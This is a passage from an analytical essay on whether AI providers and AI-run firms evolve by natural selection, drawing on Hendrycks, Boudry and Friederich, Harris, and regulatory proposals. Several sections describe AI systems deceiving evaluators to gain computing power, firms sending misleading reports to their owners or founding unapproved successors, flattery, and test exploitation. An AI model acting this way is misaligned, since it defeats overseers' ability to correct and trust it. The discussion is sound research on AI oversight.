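In the worked example, an update by all three providers could undo in a day the changes that had built up over four rounds of selection among poster shops. If the differences that matter are between models, the population that evolves may therefore be the providers or their models rather than the shops. The shops would then matter mainly because they decide which models to pay for.

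Lewontin's conditions also apply to this claim. It holds only if models differ, those differences affect which models or providers succeed, and later models inherit the differences.

### Variation, success and inheritance among providers

Models differ, as the medical tests and the donation game showed. Providers also differ in success. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for access to language models, reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months.

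Inheritance is the condition for natural selection that model providers may not meet, because they seldom produce new providers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, but they could take only their own knowledge with them, as in the human spin-offs that Yudkowsky describes. Providers mostly persist and grow or shrink. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), count growth without clear reproduction, as in empires, among the marginal cases of natural selection.

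Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that models inherit traits from earlier models even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. That seems right, but a provider that notices an unwanted trait can try to remove it from the next model. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. How much a model inherits therefore depends partly on what the provider notices and wants to keep, and traits that nobody has thought to test for are the most likely to persist.

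### How many providers there are

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For example, three providers with 32%, 40% and 28% of the market score 3,408, the same as about 2.9 equal-sized providers.

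Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index from usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to models from many companies. About a dozen providers accounted for that usage on July 20, 2026. The largest had 19%, and no other reached 16%. The table compares this measure with two others.

| Measure | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|
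| Market shares (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Market shares (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Usage on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released, by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | About 490 | About 20 |

The OpenRouter figure probably makes the market look more varied than it is, because a service that makes switching easy attracts customers who want to switch. Akimitsu warns that the figure covers one platform and is not a census. The last row counts models released, regardless of how much they were used. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes its 2026 figure as moderate concentration, but United States agencies have treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023.

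The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three outside suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that financial firms named. Five to nine equal-sized providers is a reasonable working figure for 2026. The number has tended to rise since 2023, whereas we would expect it to fall if selection were already concentrating the market on one model.

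### Customers' money and the next model

Selection among firms could affect the providers by changing their revenue. If each poster shop pays its provider the same amount, provider C's revenue rises by 40% when it goes from 200 shops to 280, while A's falls by 20%. C can then spend more on its next model, which may attract more shops and help them prosper.

Some providers depend heavily on business customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and software developers. Customers also tend to stay. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies often add a second provider without dropping the first. A customer that prospers is therefore likely to spend some of its growing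 budget with its existing provider, though perhaps not all of it.

But revenue reveals little about why customers prospered. C's managers would see that sales had risen by 40%, but they wouldn't necessarily know that the model's tendency to retain surplus was the reason, and they might train that tendency away while improving something else. The feedback gives C more money for design without making the next model resemble the last.

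A trait that benefits a provider may also harm its customers. Providers commonly charge by the token, so a shop whose agents write long answers pays more, whether or not it makes a profit. In the arithmetic market where text cost money, selection among customers roughly halved the average length of answers, and would have cut a provider's revenue per answer by as much. Selection among providers would then oppose selection among customers by favouring longer answers.

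A provider may also enter its customers' business. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with coding tools such as Cursor that run on Anthropic's own models. *The Inference Bottleneck* models whether such a provider gains by giving rivals worse service. In the model, treating customers equally is roughly the most profitable policy overall given Anthropic's mix of revenue, but a gap in service may still appear among coding tools. A provider could therefore take a profitable niche from its own customers.

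For now, this feedback hardly involves AI-run firms. Few of them make a profit, so nearly all the business revenue that pays for new models comes from human-run companies. Investors can also fund a provider's model training for years while its customers do badly.

### Chance among a handful of providers

Even if better models earned their providers more, luck could decide which provider wins. A standard formula from population genetics gives the chance that one new variant, with a relative advantage of s, eventually takes over a population of N equal members:

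P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A variant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N. The last column of the table assumes that helpful and neutral variants arise equally often.

| Members | Neutral variant takes over | Variant with a 10% advantage takes over | Share of takeovers by the helpful variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 29% | 59% |
| 9 | 11% | 22% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 18% | 99% |

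A variant that takes over among 1,000 poster shops is almost certainly helpful, but one that takes over among five providers is only somewhat more likely to be helpful than not. The formula assumes that members leave successors in rounds and that chance affects them independently. These assumptions fit providers badly, so the figures are only a rough guide. They do show that a provider's dominance is not enough to infer that its model's habits helped it win.

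There are more models than providers. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, and a provider may train many candidates before releasing one. The objection about small numbers therefore applies only to providers as companies. Selection among candidate models could be strong, but the important fact is that the provider's staff do it deliberately, using tests.

### Removing a skill by design

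Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI systems may change through large leaps designed from scratch rather than through small modifications. Suppose, for example, that a provider leaves material on cyberattacks out of its next model's training to limit misuse. The old model scored 30% on a hacking test. The new one scores 80%, and would have scored 90% with the material.

The provider decides on the 10-point drop before any customer has used the model, so the drop does not come from competition between models and belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation. The much larger rise from the old model's score belongs there too. Deliberate design can therefore change a model a great deal in one generation, although removing one dangerous skill may be hard if the skill depends on the model's general ability.

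Boudry and Friederich distinguish directing variation (choosing what to change) from directing selection (choosing what to keep), and consider the second more important. In the example, the provider directs the variation, but customers decide whether the new model succeeds, and those who want a model for security testing may prefer a rival's. If the weights are open, customers can also retrain the model on the missing material. Redesign is therefore a good reason to doubt that models evolve by small inherited steps, but redesigned models still face competition.

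### Distillation between rivals

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass traits between competing providers. It does not require access to the stronger model's weights.

Suppose A and B in the worked example train on C's outputs and each closes half its gap to C. A's customers then keep 0.35 of their surplus instead of 0.20, and B's keep 0.40 instead of 0.30. The market average rises from 0.30 to 0.40, about four times the gain from a round of selection between providers. But the variance between providers falls from 0.012 to 0.003, so further selection between them would raise the average much less.

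Horizontal transfer is the movement of genes between lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the example of bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes that other lineages have already evolved. Horizontal transfer can therefore make adaptation faster. Boudry and Friederich emphasise that natural selection also "loses traction" as developers share improvements and lines of descent become tangled. Both effects occur when providers copy a trait from one another, because the trait spreads quickly and the differences between providers shrink.

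Distillation may copy only some of a model's traits. A trait that shows in the outputs, such as a habit of advising firms to save, can pass to any student model. Hidden preferences, like the one for owls, generally passed only between models with the same base. A customer who switches from one provider's model to a rival model distilled from it may therefore get the same skills with different unnoticed faults. The customer also gains less independence than one would expect from changing companies.

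Together, the objections make it hard to regard providers as a population that evolves mainly by natural selection. Providers vary and compete, but there are few of them, they copy one another, and they change their models on purpose. They look more like breeders of models.

### The dispute over competition and domestication

Whether breeding keeps AI safe is disputed. Hendrycks argues that competition can produce selfish AI even if nobody wants it. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. In his example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, so it will tend to do better. Rival companies must then loosen the limits on their own agents or lose business. People also hand over more decisions as agents prove reliable, so they gradually lose the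 ability to correct the result.

Hendrycks tells an optimistic story about a fictional laboratory called OpenMind, whose careful researchers build an algorithm that dominates the market, so their intentions shape nearly all advanced AI agents. He considers the story highly improbable. Shared foundation models do let a few companies shape most agents, as in the story, but a large market share isn't enough to make a company trustworthy.

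His argument also applies to firms that share a model, because his example of variation is an instruction. Two poster shops can rent the same model and instruct it to follow different limits. The provider can block the looser instruction only if its model refuses to follow it.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so a system that shows signs of selfishness should do worse. Competition can even improve safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a lapse can help ruin an airline, as it did Pan Am after the Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. They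 also don't equate domesticated with safe, since people breed fighting dogs too.

This describes the providers well. Their staff choose what to train and release, and customers and regulators punish obvious misbehaviour. Boudry and Friederich do not extend the argument to AI-run firms that rent a model, but their criterion clearly applies to them. A shop is domesticated if its owner decides whether to clone it. If it uses retained surplus to found successors that nobody has approved, it has gone feral, even though the provider still controls its model. A reader of one of Boudry's essays remarked that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. A feral shop might keep even more, because each successor would get the provider's current model.

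In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They consider the comparison with farm animals too reassuring, because AI developers select for intelligence, which affects whether people can keep control, whereas breeders selected cattle for milk, which does not. In passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they add that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and downstream platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Incomplete control also favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

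The argument about stages comes close to the distinction between providers and their customers. In the case of poster shops, a provider could breed a docile model while the market selects the instructions, memories and tools that make the most money with it. The same model could be subject to breeder conditions at its provider and contribute to an ecosystem among the firms.

Boudry answers that selectors are still breeders even when many of them act independently. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and their different preferences made it less likely that every variety would converge on one type. He also observes that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

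His point about different preferences is weaker for firms than for crops or dogs. Owners may want different posters, but any shop that can't pay its bills goes bankrupt, so traits that help a firm keep its money could spread across the whole market.

Boudry condensed his case into a PNAS commentary, and the three authors replied in July. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Given the stakes, it argues, regulators should act before the danger is certain. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged animals from the outside, and that excessive precaution has done great harm, for instance by delaying vaccines. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

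The worry about rare failures is especially serious for a shared model, because a provider that overlooks a rare fault spreads it much more widely than a dog breeder would. Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's decisions is disastrous. A provider that tests 1,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of seeing a disastrous one. If 10,000 shops then each use the model for 100 decisions a day, about ten disasters will happen every day.

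Boudry's strongest argument is that a model gains no offspring by deceiving someone, so it lacks the feedback that gives living things interests of their own. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures".

An AI-run firm could have that feedback. It is a whole system that can go bankrupt or leave successors, and misleading reports to its owner might keep it open long enough to be copied. Neither Boudry nor Drexler applies the idea to such firms, and it holds only if firms really do survive or fail by their results. But it suggests that the domestication argument, which is persuasive for models and their providers, is less reassuring about firms that help decide whether they are copied.

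### AIs that design their successors

Breeding would change if the models took over the design work. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) imagines that each AI program designs its successors while people decide how much computing power each program gets. This amount is the program's fitness. Because a designed successor may have little in common with its parent, Harris represents descent as an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice.

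Fitness need not rise in this theory. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, selection has nothing better to choose. Long-run success depends on the lineage exponent,

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

where Z(s) is the size of a program's line of descendants after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is the line's average growth factor per generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while a second program and all its descendants have 1.5. After two generations the first line is still larger, by 3 to 2.25. After three it is behind, by 3 to 3.375, and its share then shrinks towards zero. For a provider, this would mean that a model's skill at designing good successors eventually matters more than its present sales.

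Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed positive chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy produces only exact copies of itself, so its descendants cannot lose the fitness it has reached. A provider that keeps an old model in service does something similar. Retiring the model ends this, although the provider could bring the model back if it preserves the weights.

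The theory also covers deception. Let a program's fitness be

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. If the two evolve independently, then under the same conditions both rise to their highest reachable levels. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators but not for exploiting flaws in the tests. The same reasoning can apply to shops. An investor who clones the shops with the most money in the bank gives them less reason to write flattering reports, but a shop could still fill its account by cheating its customers.

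The theory excludes distillation because it does not allow lineages to merge or AIs to communicate. It also tracks average population shares, so it ignores the luck that could decide a contest among five or nine companies. Both omissions matter a great deal among providers. The theory's warning about deception is more useful than its prediction that fitness will reach a maximum.

### Supervising a few breeders

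If a dozen providers breed the models, a regulator could test their work before it reached thousands of firms. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking whether a system can copy itself, keep inherited changes, create variation, face selection and access external tools. Under their proposal, developers of powerful agents would record the descent of instructions, memories, tools and merged models, and could release agents only within fixed limits, such as no unsupervised self-deployment.

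The customer firms hold many of these items. A provider can test how its model behaves, but it may not know that one shop's memory file came from another shop, or who decided to found the second shop. Regulators would need such records from firms as well. Those records would also supply the fraction of a parent's own traits that its successor keeps, which was the hardest figure to obtain in the worked example.

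*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, recommends absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction. That is impossible for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Control would also have to extend across national borders, because models from Chinese developers drew about 66% of OpenRouter usage in July 2026 and American models 33%, by Akimitsu's figures. There are even fewer companies to supervise further up the supply chain, where one firm makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips and another does about 90% of the advanced packaging. Controlling these firms could limit how much computing power exists, but it would not stop a model from lying to its users.

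Concentrating supervision also makes each mistake by a provider or regulator more harmful. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concern that financial firms have few alternatives for models and computing power, including for services whose failure could threaten a firm's safety or financial stability. More providers would help only if their models fail in different ways. With OpenRouter's market shares, updates that each shift a provider's customers by 0.10 would typically move the market average by 0.034 if the updates were independent, but by 0.075 if their correlation were 0.5. A regulator that made every provider train its models to pass the same test could raise that correlation, and any fault the test missed might then appear in every provider's models.
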